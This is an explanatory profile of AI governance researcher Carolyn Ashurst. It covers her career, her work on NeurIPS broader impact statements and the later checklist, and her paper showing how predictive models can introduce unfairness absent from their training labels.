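# Carolyn Ashurst: from mathematics and data science to AI governance research

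## Who is Carolyn Ashurst, and how did she come to AI governance?

Carolyn Ashurst is a UK-based researcher in AI governance, the study and design of the rules, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. She trained as a mathematician and worked as a data scientist in government and finance before moving to the University of Oxford. In 2021 she joined the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and AI. She now leads the work on trust in AI for national security at the Turing's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS).

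Her best-known work concerns an experiment at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to add a broader impact statement to their papers, describing the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst helped write advice for authors on the new rule and co-wrote an analysis of its risks. The conference dropped the separate section a year later. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) then presented a dataset of the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. She has also written about the ethics of machine-learning research more widely and about algorithmic fairness, the study of when data-driven systems treat groups of people unjustly.

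Most of what Ashurst has made public about her career comes from two short biographies. One is the *Carolyn Ashurst* page of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose expert group on the future of AI she belongs to. The other, more recent, is on LLRX, an online journal about law and technology. Both say she wants to know how to ensure that AI and other digital technologies are "researched, developed and used responsibly". Of these three concerns, research matters most for understanding her. Much of AI governance deals with products and the companies that sell them, but Ashurst became known for her work on an earlier stage, when a method exists only as a paper and perhaps nobody has built anything with it yet.

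### Mathematics, government and finance

Ashurst holds a PhD in mathematics from the University of Bath. Neither biography gives the title, subject or date of her thesis, and those details are hard to find elsewhere. She may have worked on statistics, or on pure mathematics unrelated to data.

Early in her career, Ashurst worked as a data and research scientist "in various roles within government and finance", according to her OECD page. The LLRX biography adds that these were technical roles involving machine learning and digital systems, so she had some practical experience with the technology before she began to study how to govern it. Neither source names an employer, gives dates, or specifies whether she worked in government or finance first.

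An online bibliography of computer science, *Carolyn Ashurst*, lists at least 15 papers by her, all from 2021 to 2024, so it does not show what she did earlier. The dates are consistent with an earlier career outside academic publishing, but she could have written mathematics papers at Bath that a computer science database would not include.

The biographies also don't explain why she changed fields. Her publications show that she kept doing technical work after the change. In 2021 she co-authored RAFT, a benchmark that measures how well AI models can sort real-world text into categories after seeing only a few examples. Her 2022 paper *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* contains mathematical proofs about when a predictive model introduces unfairness that its training labels lacked.

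### Oxford, FHI and GovAI

Ashurst was a Senior Research Scholar at Oxford. Her biographies don't name her department, but papers and event pages from the time list her at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and its Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

FHI was a research institute in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study questions about humanity's long-term prospects, including the risks of advanced AI. GovAI was the part of FHI that dealt with politics and institutions. According to GovAI, Allan Dafoe founded the centre in 2018, when he was an associate professor at Oxford working on the international politics of AI. It took over from two earlier groups, one at Oxford and one at Yale.

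Dafoe's idea of governance was broad enough to include a conference's submission rules. Dafoe and Prunkl (2020), in *AI Governance and Ethics*, presented the centre's work at an Oxford seminar that January. In the University of Oxford's transcript, Dafoe describes governance as the processes by which people make decisions, and says norms and policies help shape them. On that definition, NeurIPS governs AI research when it tells authors what a paper must contain, even though it has no legal power over anybody.

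GovAI was a small centre, with a core team of nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators, according to its 2020 annual report. It thanked three funders: Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology; and the European Research Council. Its subjects that year included China's AI industry, competition law, and a proposal that AI companies promise in advance to share any extremely large profits. Dafoe wrote that the group was highly uncertain about the problem it faced, technically and geopolitically, and so wanted a diverse portfolio of expertise. Ashurst worked on another of the group's subjects, "AI researcher responsibility and impact statements".

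*A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement* (Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues, 2020) is her earliest known publication in AI governance. It is an unofficial guide to a task that most machine-learning researchers had never had to do. GovAI reported more than 14,000 views, compared with roughly 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference. The figure is high for a blog post on research policy, although one reader can account for several views and some of the traffic must have come from people with no paper to submit.

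In the same annual report, the entry for the guide puts "Ethics in Ai Institute" in brackets after Ashurst's name, which would make her a member of a different Oxford body, the university's new Institute for Ethics in AI. This is probably a mistake, because the report generally gives bracketed affiliations to outsiders and none to GovAI's own staff. In another entry, for a paper Ashurst wrote with the philosopher Carina Prunkl, the ethics institute appears after Prunkl's name and Ashurst has no affiliation. Prunkl has none in the entry for the guide, so the bracket may have been put after the wrong name.

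The website of a workshop that Ashurst helped to run at NeurIPS (2020) also lists her under GovAI. Her co-organiser Campbell (2021) gives her affiliation as "Governance of AI, Future of Humanity Institute" in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), dated 17 February 2021, lists her at FHI.

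GovAI left Oxford soon afterwards. Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the university would not let him hold both appointments, and GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his Oxford one. The group therefore decided to become an independent non-profit, in June 2021 according to the *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which supplied much of the field's early money and staff. GovAI has since grown much larger. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher there when Ashurst was, now directs it, and it mainly studies the threats that general-purpose AI systems may pose to security. FHI closed in April 2024.

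### The move to the Turing

Ashurst appears to have moved from FHI to the Turing between February and November 2021. The February paper lists her at FHI, and the study of the impact statements, which she and her colleagues submitted on 2 November, lists her at the Turing. These dates are approximate because an affiliation on a paper can lag behind a change of job. Neither paper gives her job title. The OECD page lists her as Senior Research Associate in Safe and Ethical AI but gives no date. She may have held that title from her first day at the Turing, though no public source confirms this.

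GovAI left Oxford in the middle of those nine months, but no public source connects its departure with Ashurst's. Alexis Carlier, who had joined GovAI as a project manager and co-authored the November paper, is listed under FHI in the first version and under the independent GovAI in a later version by Ashurst and colleagues. Ashurst had already moved to the Turing by the time of the first version.

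Unlike FHI, the Turing is a national institute. The UK government set it up in 2015 for data science and added AI to its remit two years later. CharityJob's recruitment profile, *The Alan Turing Institute*, lists it as a registered charity and gives its purpose as advancing research in both fields "to change the world for the better". The Turing is a natural fit for someone with Ashurst's background, since it employs people who build data-driven systems as well as people who worry about them.

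| Post or qualification | Where | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | University of Bath | Date not public | OECD; LLRX |
| Data and research scientist, several roles | Government and finance; employers not public | Dates not public | OECD; LLRX |
| Senior Research Scholar | University of Oxford (GovAI, within FHI) | In post by December 2020; still listed in February 2021 | OECD for the title; NeurIPS and Prunkl and colleagues for the place and dates |
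| Senior Research Associate in Safe and Ethical AI | The Turing | At the Turing by November 2021; start date in this post not public | OECD for the title; Ashurst and colleagues for the date |

### The people she worked with

Ashurst has published nearly all her work with co-authors, who fall into fairly distinct groups. The Oxford group formed around impact statements. Seven people wrote the 2020 guide, and five of them, including Ashurst, were among the six who wrote the February 2021 paper.

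Dafoe was GovAI's director. Markus Anderljung worked with him at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and handled enquiries from people who wanted to join the centre. Prunkl had been in FHI's Research Scholars Programme, and FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* announced her move to a postdoctoral fellowship at the Institute for Ethics in AI, which began in October 2020. She kept a tie to FHI, and the paper lists her at both institutes. Prunkl and colleagues list Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, at FHI, while GovAI's annual report lists him at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Both could be right if he had a job at one and an affiliation with the other.

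Yarin Gal and Toby Shevlane co-wrote the guide but not the later paper. Gal was in Oxford's computer science department, and Shevlane was an Oxford researcher at GovAI who studied whether publishing AI research helps those who would misuse it. Helena Webb, also from computer science at Oxford, worked only on the paper. The mix of people suited the subject, because a rule requiring technical researchers to predict social effects needs criticism from people who know how such researchers work as well as from people who study institutions.

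Several of this group have since changed jobs. Dafoe is a senior director at Google DeepMind, and Shevlane runs Mantic, an AI forecasting company. Anderljung is still at GovAI as a principal researcher, according to its team page, which does not list Ashurst as staff or as an affiliate.

A second circle came together while she was still at Oxford, through the workshop at NeurIPS. Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, ran it online on 12 December 2020. Ashurst's four fellow organisers came from outside Oxford:

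- Rosie Campbell worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups.
- Deborah Raji was at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser.
- Solon Barocas was at Microsoft.
- Stuart Russell led the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

The workshop addressed a disagreement that the new rule had exposed. Some people saw impact statements as a first step towards building ethical reflection into research. Others doubted that AI researchers were the right people to judge the social effects of their own work, since this may require different expertise and input from the people the work could harm. The organisers gave most of the day to panels. Campbell explained that people had argued about the statements at length on social media, where the format does not always help productive disagreement.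 The speakers included philosophers, journal and foundation staff, critics of the technology industry, and a worker from Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace where researchers hire people to label data. The organisers also accepted 15 papers. Prunkl, Anderljung and Shevlane, from the Oxford circle, were involved in this project too, as members of the programme committee.

All the organisers except Russell later co-wrote *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022). By the time it was published, Ashurst was at the Turing and Campbell had moved to OpenAI. Barocas was at both Microsoft Research and Cornell University, and Raji was at both the Mozilla Foundation and Berkeley.

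Her collaborators on fairness are a more mathematical group. She wrote *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* with Ryan Carey, who was at Oxford, and with Silvia Chiappa and Tom Everitt of DeepMind. She wrote a 2023 survey with Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge who also led work on safe and ethical AI at the Turing. The survey covers how to test a system for unfairness when nobody has recorded the race, sex or age of the people it affects.

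## What did she argue and find about NeurIPS impact statements?

NeurIPS announced the impact-statement requirement in early 2020. The organisers reasoned that because machine learning now affected so many people, researchers had to think about "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as useful products.

The rule was fairly light. As Prunkl and colleagues describe it, researchers with very theoretical papers could write that a discussion of impact did not apply to them. NeurIPS asked reviewers to check whether a paper dealt with its impact adequately, but it would not reject a paper for a poor statement alone. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

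### Ethics review and the guide for authors

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in the same year. Technical reviewers could flag papers that worried them, and flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 specialists in fields such as AI policy and fairness. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow quoted the chairs' account of the results in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Thirteen papers reached the specialists. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on conditions, which included rewriting the impact section and removing problematic datasets. The conference received more than 9,400 submissions, and the thirteen reviewed cases are a poor guide to how many raised ethical problems, because flagged papers with weak technical reviews never reached the specialists.

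Fortnow could not tell what criteria led to the four rejections. He accepted that the authors might have breached professional ethics or used biased data, but he worried about rejecting papers "because you don't like the outcome or the questions they ask". Prunkl and colleagues similarly complained that authors still could not see how reviewers assessed the impact statements.

Authors also had little official help with writing the statements. NeurIPS gave them a template with four bullet points and a few examples. The guide that Ashurst co-wrote offered some further help, as did another by the computer scientist Brent Hecht. In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers about the requirement. Examples of statements would be most useful to them, said 92%, and guidelines were the next most popular request. Abuhamad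 and Rheault suggested that the conference could draw on Ashurst's guide when it wrote its own guidelines.

### What older systems of review suggested

When Prunkl, Ashurst and their co-authors wrote their February 2021 paper, hardly anybody had studied the finished statements, so they looked at older attempts to make researchers think about the effects of their work. These included institutional review boards, the ethics committees that approve research on people. Some Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conferences also check the ethics of papers that involve users or their data, and research funders often ask applicants to describe the benefits they expect.

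| Mechanism | Research covered | Effects considered | Benefits or harms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 requirement | All except very theoretical work | Includes later uses of the research | Both | After the research |
| Institutional review boards | Research on people | Effects of the research process | Both | Before the research |
| Some ACM conferences | Varies | Effects of the research process | Both | After the research |
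| Funding bodies | All | Includes later uses of the research | Mainly benefits | Before the research |

The comparison gave them several reasons for caution. Review boards have a much narrower job than NeurIPS authors had, yet many studies have found that different boards reach different verdicts. Conferences that take ethics seriously can also run into trouble. In 2015 the ACM's SIGCOMM conference received a paper whose authors had measured internet censorship through thousands of people's browsers without asking them. After long debate, the committee published it with a note about the ethical controversy, because the field had not agreed on a norm.

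A British experiment came closest to the NeurIPS task. A funder asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

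Building on a 2018 proposal by Hecht and others to change peer review, Prunkl and colleagues still thought impact statements could have four benefits, which they called anticipation, action, reflection and coordination. Researchers know the technical limits of their methods and can often anticipate applications before outsiders do, which gives regulators more time. People can then act on the warning. A researcher might develop a safeguard, or the public might pressure a company. Authors who reflect on one paper might choose their next project differently. Anyone who reads many statements can see where the field agrees about a risk and where it needs help from other disciplines.

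The case for action is weaker than the others, because authors wrote their statements after finishing the research. A statement could warn other people or influence the next project, but it came too late to change the paper's research question or experiments.

Against these benefits they set six possible harms:

- Statements might be uninformative, misleading or too speculative. Some reviewers had already complained on social media about their quality.
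- The exercise might trivialise ethics, by suggesting that a computer scientist can settle in a paragraph what a social scientist would need to study carefully.
- Researchers who found the task burdensome or punitive might turn against responsible research in general.
- Readers might feel a false sense of security if authors overstated benefits or left out risks.
- NeurIPS might give the impression that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work, or that ethics is a box to tick at the end.
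- The research community might split along political or institutional lines.

Impact statements are hard to write partly because one machine-learning method may have hundreds of uses, and even specialists struggle to predict the effects of a single one. Authors also work to tight deadlines, most have no training in assessing impacts, and their employers may prefer them not to dwell on certain risks. They may also judge their own work too kindly. NeurIPS made the task harder by not explaining exactly what the statements were for. An author who thinks the aim is to identify unethical research will write something different from one who thinks it is to encourage reflection.

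Prunkl and colleagues therefore recommended that conferences explain the purpose of impact statements, publish the standards reviewers use to judge them, and provide examples, training and access to ethics experts. To encourage authors to put effort into their statements, they suggested prizes, citations for good statements, and making the statements part of peer review. They also asked conferences to gather feedback, publish data and openly debate whether to keep the requirement, which they thought should depend on whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

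Some of these proposals conflict. If reviewers can reject a paper over its impact statement, authors have more reason to take the statement seriously, but also more reason to write whatever they think reviewers want. The paper acknowledges a similar problem with guidance, since too much produces boilerplate and too little produces poor statements.

### What the 1,898 statements contained

Ashurst's next study supplied some of the data that the February paper had called for. With Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Alexis Carlier, she extracted the impact statement from every paper in the 2020 proceedings and added each paper's subject and its authors' institutions. The dataset excludes statements from the thousands of papers that NeurIPS rejected.

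Ashurst and colleagues first asked how many authors had opted out by writing, in effect, that an impact statement was not applicable. They counted any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the other 361. Of these, 74 were ambiguous. Some authors wrote that a statement was not applicable but then mentioned real applications, and one wrote that a method "brings risk" without explaining the risk. The team counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, which brought the total to 185, or 10% of all papers. These judgements make little difference to the result, since counting none or all of the ambiguous statements would have given a share of about 7% or 11%.

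Subject made much more difference:

| Main subject | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, although NeurIPS had said that very theoretical work did not need one. This is weak evidence in favour of the requirement, since authors may write a few sentences just to be safe with reviewers.

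Most statements were short, with a mean length of 169 words and a median of 138. The shortest was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those questions. It raised the average for natural language processing from 223 words to 340.

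The papers came mainly from North America, Europe and Asia. Of the 1,898 papers, 1,279 had at least one author at a North American institution, 557 had one in Europe and 551 had one in Asia. Only 58 had one in Oceania, 10 in South America and three in Africa. (The published share for Asia is 27%, but the count gives 29%.) Statements averaged 182 words in papers written entirely from the United States and 135 words in those written entirely from China. Ashurst and colleagues suggested that attitudes to ethics might differ between the two countries, but also that people write less in a second language, which seems at least as likely.

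Companies were also prominent, with Google authors on 240 papers and 613 papers combining authors from industry and universities. In the November 2021 version of the study, Ashurst and colleagues wrote that industry incentives were likely to affect many academic researchers, but in the published version they wrote only that this might happen. The softer wording is safer because opt-out rates differed little between academic, industry and mixed papers, and neither these rates nor the length of a statement shows whether an employer influenced its content.

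To see whether authors discussed harms as readily as benefits, the team counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" from WordNet, a database of word meanings, leaving out cases where the author had negated the word. The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". Synonyms of "strength" also outnumbered those of "limitation", by 1.3 to 0.6.

Ashurst and colleagues rightly call these counts a "crude proxy". An author can describe a benefit, such as helping hospitals, or a harm, such as police tracking protesters, without using any synonym of "positive" or "negative". Both words also have technical meanings in machine learning, as when a medical test gives a false positive. Above all, a word count can't distinguish a grave harm from a trivial one, and it can't measure candour because it can't detect a harm that the author knew about and left out.

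Better evidence on this point comes from Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read a sample of 300 of the statements. Ashurst and colleagues report that this study found some authors left out negative effects, some denied that there were any, and some mentioned them only briefly. In the sample, 24% of statements discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy, but only 10% discussed effects on the environment and 6% effects on labour. Privacy, bias and robustness also came up often in the full set of statements that Ashurst and colleagues studied. Authors seem to have written mostly about problems that their field already recognised.

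### Critics and defenders

Some respondents to Abuhamad and Rheault's survey did not feel qualified to judge the impact of their work, and others thought their theory was so far from any application that they could only speculate. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Others objected to another burden on overworked people, or expected authors to soon copy from the previous year's papers.

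Among survey respondents who had submitted papers, a large majority spent less than two hours on the impact statement, and about 84% wrote it without help from anyone except their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed that the conference had ignored the statements when it chose papers. If they were right, it made sense to spend little time on them. However, the survey was small and open to anyone who saw it online. Only 74% of respondents had submitted to NeurIPS, and the 16% of submitters who had outside help were about six people.

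Defenders thought reflecting was worthwhile even when the resulting statement was poor. Jack Poulson, who founded a technology industry watchdog, saw "a lot of value even in getting people to think about these things", according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society republished. Some of the surveyed researchers said this thinking was the most valuable part.

The complaint about expertise is the hardest to answer. Prunkl and colleagues largely accepted it, but they pointed out that technical researchers know things that ethicists and social scientists don't, such as where a method is likely to fail. This supports asking authors to contribute and then involving other people. The complaint about burden is weaker, since a typical statement was one paragraph and had no page limit. But such a light task is unlikely to produce much serious thought.

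Ashurst's workshop in December 2020 included speakers from both sides. Its panel on peer review included Hecht and Iason Gabriel, a DeepMind researcher and the conference's ethics adviser. NeurIPS invited papers for the workshop on the strengths and limits of impact statements and how fields such as nuclear energy and synthetic biology had dealt with dangerous research. Abuhamad and Rheault presented their survey there.

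Ashurst did not call the requirement a success or a failure. In the study of the 1,898 statements, she and her colleagues found evidence of reflection and of agreement about common risks. They also found signs of poor quality and perhaps of trivialised ethics, though a very short statement may only mean that its author had little to report. They thought one year, with little guidance or warning, was too short a trial to show what such a rule could achieve. They mainly criticised the incentives, because NeurIPS had made statements compulsory but given authors little reason to write good ones. They also wanted conferences to separate the parts of responsible research, such as reproducibility and the protection of research subjects, and Ashurst took up this task in later work.

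### The checklist that replaced the requirement

By the time that study appeared, NeurIPS had changed the rule. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the conference's new programme chairs, explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They replaced the compulsory section with a list of questions about reproducibility, research ethics and social impact. Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and a "no" was not in itself a reason to reject a paper. The question on social impact covered only negative effects. Authors could discuss these anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

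This partly addressed the worry that ethics had become an add-on, since authors could now discuss harms alongside the work that might cause them. But Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could use the ninth page for another experiment instead.

The chairs wrote that they had read an author survey, listened to the speakers at the broader impacts workshop, studied what other communities did and talked to researchers. The workshop is the only documented link between Ashurst and the new policy. The chairs did not name her or cite the paper she wrote with Prunkl, which is dated only five weeks before their announcement. Some of the paper's recommendations, such as clearer guidance for authors and reviewers, resemble what NeurIPS did, but many other people were asking for the same things.

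Ethics review grew at the same time. NeurIPS (2021) issued guidelines with questions for authors, such as whether their data could identify people or contained bias against protected groups. It also recruited 105 ethics reviewers, up from 22 the year before. By 2022 the ethics reviewers' expertise covered seven categories of concern, from privacy to legal compliance, and NeurIPS (2022) let authors and technical reviewers discuss ethics reviews openly with those who wrote them.

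Many authors stopped writing about impact once it was optional. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768 of them, or 32.9%. Ashurst and colleagues had counted real attempts in 90% of the 2020 papers. The methods differ, and a search for set phrases can miss discussions that use different wording, although Liu's team found none when it checked a dozen of the papers without a match. Even so, the drop is so large that many authors in 2020 probably wrote statements only because NeurIPS required them.

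The team then read 231 of the 2021 statements closely. In 36%, the authors discussed benefits, although NeurIPS had asked only about harms. In only 11% did they propose a way to reduce a harm, and in five statements they described one they had put into practice. Other authors left the problem to the method's users, their subfield or future research. Liu and colleagues worried that writing such a statement might strengthen an author's belief that the consequences are somebody else's responsibility. Prunkl and colleagues had not listed this danger among their six.

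Ethics reviewers had more success in getting authors to respond. Liu and colleagues examined 96 reviews of 50 papers from 2021. Whenever authors replied, they were open to at least some of the suggestions. About two-thirds of the reviews asked for additional material, usually more discussion or documentation, while only six asked authors to remove anything. The sample excludes 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews were not public, and their authors may have been less receptive.

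By 2023, NeurIPS asked authors in its checklist whether they had discussed negative social impacts, but only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". By contrast, the other leading machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), had introduced its own impact-statement requirement by February 2024, according to Jessica's (2024) post on a statistics blog, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*.

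## What did her work on safe and ethical AI at the Turing show?

Ashurst had urged conferences to separate the parts of responsible research, and in 2022 she and her colleagues proposed a way to do it in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning*. They argue that some disputes about research ethics arise because people have different problems in mind. They sort these problems into three categories, which they divide into ten components.

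### Three kinds of ethical problem

Research integrity concerns whether readers can rely on a paper's findings. Researchers who illustrate a paper on image generation with only the best pictures their model produced mislead readers, even if nobody ever uses the model.

Harms of the research process affect people while the research is going on. Research subjects are the familiar example, but these harms can also affect poorly paid workers who label violent or racist images for training data, and bystanders, such as people near a self-driving car that researchers are testing on a public road.

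Downstream consequences come from later uses of the research. OpenAI at first restricted access to one of its language models because people could have used it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. That risk would exist even if the developers reported their results honestly and treated everyone involved well.

When researchers tried to predict criminality from people's appearance, a large group of scholars called for the work to be retracted, arguing that it rested on discredited ideas and could perpetuate injustice. More careful statistics would not have addressed the objection about injustice.

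The distinctions matter in practice because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Ashurst and colleagues point out that protecting the privacy of research subjects can make possible a study whose results other people later use to invade privacy. Suppose a laboratory develops a way to recognise people by their walk. It gets consent from every volunteer and stores the videos securely, so a committee that considers only the volunteers has no reason to object. But others could later use the method to identify people who walk past a camera and never consented.

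No single mechanism covers all three categories. Publishing code helps others check a result but doesn't help data workers. Impact statements are one of several ways to address downstream consequences. Stanford University uses another, in which researchers applying for funding describe possible harms and a panel reviews their statements. Unlike the NeurIPS statements, this review happens early enough to change the project.

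Ashurst and colleagues judged the mechanisms for downstream consequences to be the least developed, with little agreement about how they should work or whether they would. They also found gaps in the older categories:

- Few rules protect data workers and bystanders, although review boards have long protected research subjects.
- Machine-learning papers often don't have to disclose how much computing power they used, which affects both the environment and other people's ability to repeat the work.
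- Researchers compete on shared benchmarks, and this can reward small improvements that hold only for one dataset.
- Private companies control much of the money and equipment, so the usual rules on conflicts of interest may be too weak.

The paper suggests that a researcher's responsibility for downstream consequences may depend on how close the work is to deployment and how much it makes newly possible. This would give conferences a better basis for exemptions than exempting theory in general. Ashurst and her co-authors also warned against making researchers compensate for a lack of laws on deployed systems, which partly answers NeurIPS authors' earlier complaint about burden.

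The paper is a classification. It doesn't test whether any of the mechanisms work or measure how much of the disagreement comes from confusion. Two researchers could accept all ten components and still disagree about whether to publish a method that criminals might use.

### How a model can add unfairness to fair labels

One way to assess downstream consequences is to measure whether a system treats groups unequally. People often blame this on the training data, since a model that learns from biased decisions tends to repeat them. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* shows that a model can also create a gap between groups that was not in its training labels, which are the outcomes it learns to predict, such as whether an applicant passed a test.

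Ashurst and her three co-authors call their measure of this effect introduced total variation. They define it as:

|E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|

Y is the label, Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the model's prediction, and E is the expected value, or average. The sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, divides people into a baseline group, a₀, and a marginalised group, a₁, so E(Y | a₁) is the average label in the marginalised group. The formula subtracts the gap between the groups' average labels from the gap between their average predictions. The outer bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. A positive result means the model has widened the gap, while zero means the model has reproduced it.

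In the paper's hiring example, a model uses only applicants' degree subjects to predict whether they will pass a test. Among the men, 80% have degrees in maths and 20% in statistics. Among the women, the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. The pass rate for men is therefore 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506, and the rate for women is 0.494, a gap of 0.012.

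Suppose the developers make the model answer "pass" or "fail" and score it only on how often it is right. It scores best by passing every mathematician and failing every statistician. It then passes 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the gap is 0.6 and the introduced total variation is 0.588. This gains very little accuracy, as the model is right only 51% of the time.

The result changes if the developers have the model predict a probability and use a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, such as mean squared error. The best model gives mathematicians a probability of 0.51 and statisticians 0.49. The average predictions for men and women match their real pass rates, so the model adds nothing to the existing gap of 0.012.

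This measure differs from equalised odds, a common fairness standard that requires similar predictions for people with the same true outcome, whatever their group. When the label is yes or no, a model that meets equalised odds can't introduce a gap. But a model that introduces no gap can still fail equalised odds, as the probability version of the hiring model does.

### When it helps to tell the model a person's sex

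Probabilities are not always enough. In the paper's music example, a model uses the result of an initial test to predict who will pass the final test of a course. The group has equal numbers of men and women, and half of each sex have high aptitude. Regardless of sex, 95% of people with high aptitude pass the final test, and 5% of those with low aptitude do. The labels therefore contain no gap between men and women.

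The initial test is biased, however. All the men with high aptitude pass it, but only 90% of the women with high aptitude do. (People with low aptitude pass 5% of the time.) On these assumptions, the best possible predictions are:

| | Model knows only the initial result | Model also knows sex |
|---|---|---|
| Men who passed | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Women who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Men who failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
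| Women who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for all men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for all women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

(The published table has 0.703 for women who passed when the model does not know their sex, and 0.01 for men who failed when it does. Both appear to be misprints.)

A man who fails the initial test must have low aptitude, but a woman who fails may have been unlucky. A model that isn't given anyone's sex has to give them the same score, which is too high for the men and too low for the women. More women than men fail, so the women's average score falls and the model introduces a gap of 0.04. If the model is given each person's sex, it can correct for the bias in the test, and the gap disappears.

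The same reasoning applies well beyond this example. If a model predicts the average label for people with a given set of features, and sex is one of those features, then its average prediction for women equals the average label for women. The same is true for men, so the gap between the sexes in average predictions equals the gap in average labels.

This counts against "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a system can avoid discrimination by ignoring which group people belong to. As Höltgen and Oliver (2025) note in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, machine-learning researchers have long criticised the idea as insufficient. Ashurst and her co-authors added to this criticism by showing when ignoring the attribute can itself produce the gap.

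Closing the gap lowers some people's scores. Women who passed the initial test drop from 0.905 to 0.903, and a talented woman might reasonably object to losing marks because of her sex. The paper discusses only this loss, but men who failed the initial test lose far more, dropping from 0.095 to 0.05. Their new score is accurate, though that may not console the few who would have passed the final test.

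The remedy also stops working if the school turns the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would accept everyone who passed the initial test and reject everyone who failed, whether or not the model was given their sex. That would admit 52.5% of the men and 47.5% of the women. Ashurst and her co-authors point out that accepting people at random, each with their predicted probability, would keep the gap closed. But a school would struggle to explain to a candidate with a score of 0.9 that she had been rejected by chance. The remedy suits cases where the output is naturally an amount, such as an insurance payment.

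### What the total gap can hide

A model can also be unfair in a way that introduced total variation does not detect. In another of the paper's examples, human reviewers scoring CVs value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points each, but unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model is then trained on these scores with only the degree as input. Because 80% of the mathematicians are men and 80% of the statisticians are women, it gives maths 5.6 points and statistics 4.4.

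The gap between men and women is 2 points in the reviewers' scores and only 0.72 in the model's, so introduced total variation is negative and the model looks like an improvement. But the model penalises statisticians, including men, for choosing a subject that many women study. The paper detects this with a second measure, which compares the effects that pass through one variable. Here the effect through the degree rises from zero in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's. An auditor who accepted degree as a fair criterion and looked no further would miss this penalty.

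### How far the results reach

The paper's theorems let an auditor look for these problems before anyone builds the model. The auditor draws a graph with arrows from each variable to those it influences. Training can favour an introduced gap only if some feature that helps prediction is statistically linked to the sensitive attribute. If the scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities, the model must also lack the attribute and be able to predict better with it. The music example meets this further condition, but the hiring example does not, because sex adds no information about test results beyond what the degree provides.

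A graph can rule out such an incentive but can't confirm one, because the size and direction of the effects depend on the data. To see how often gaps appear, Ashurst and her co-authors generated random models with six variables, 1,000 for each of the two criteria. The introduced gap was above 0.01 in 20% of the models that met the general condition, using all-or-nothing scoring, and in 16% of those that also met the further condition, using probability scoring.

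The paper describes this as "a large proportion of the time", which seems overstated, since at least four in five models had no gap of that size. Random models are also a poor guide to how often hiring or lending systems have the problem.

The theorems apply to models that predict as well as their features allow. Real models often predict less well because they have too little data or are too simple, and they may introduce gaps for other reasons. The measure is also based on group averages, so it guarantees nothing for any individual.

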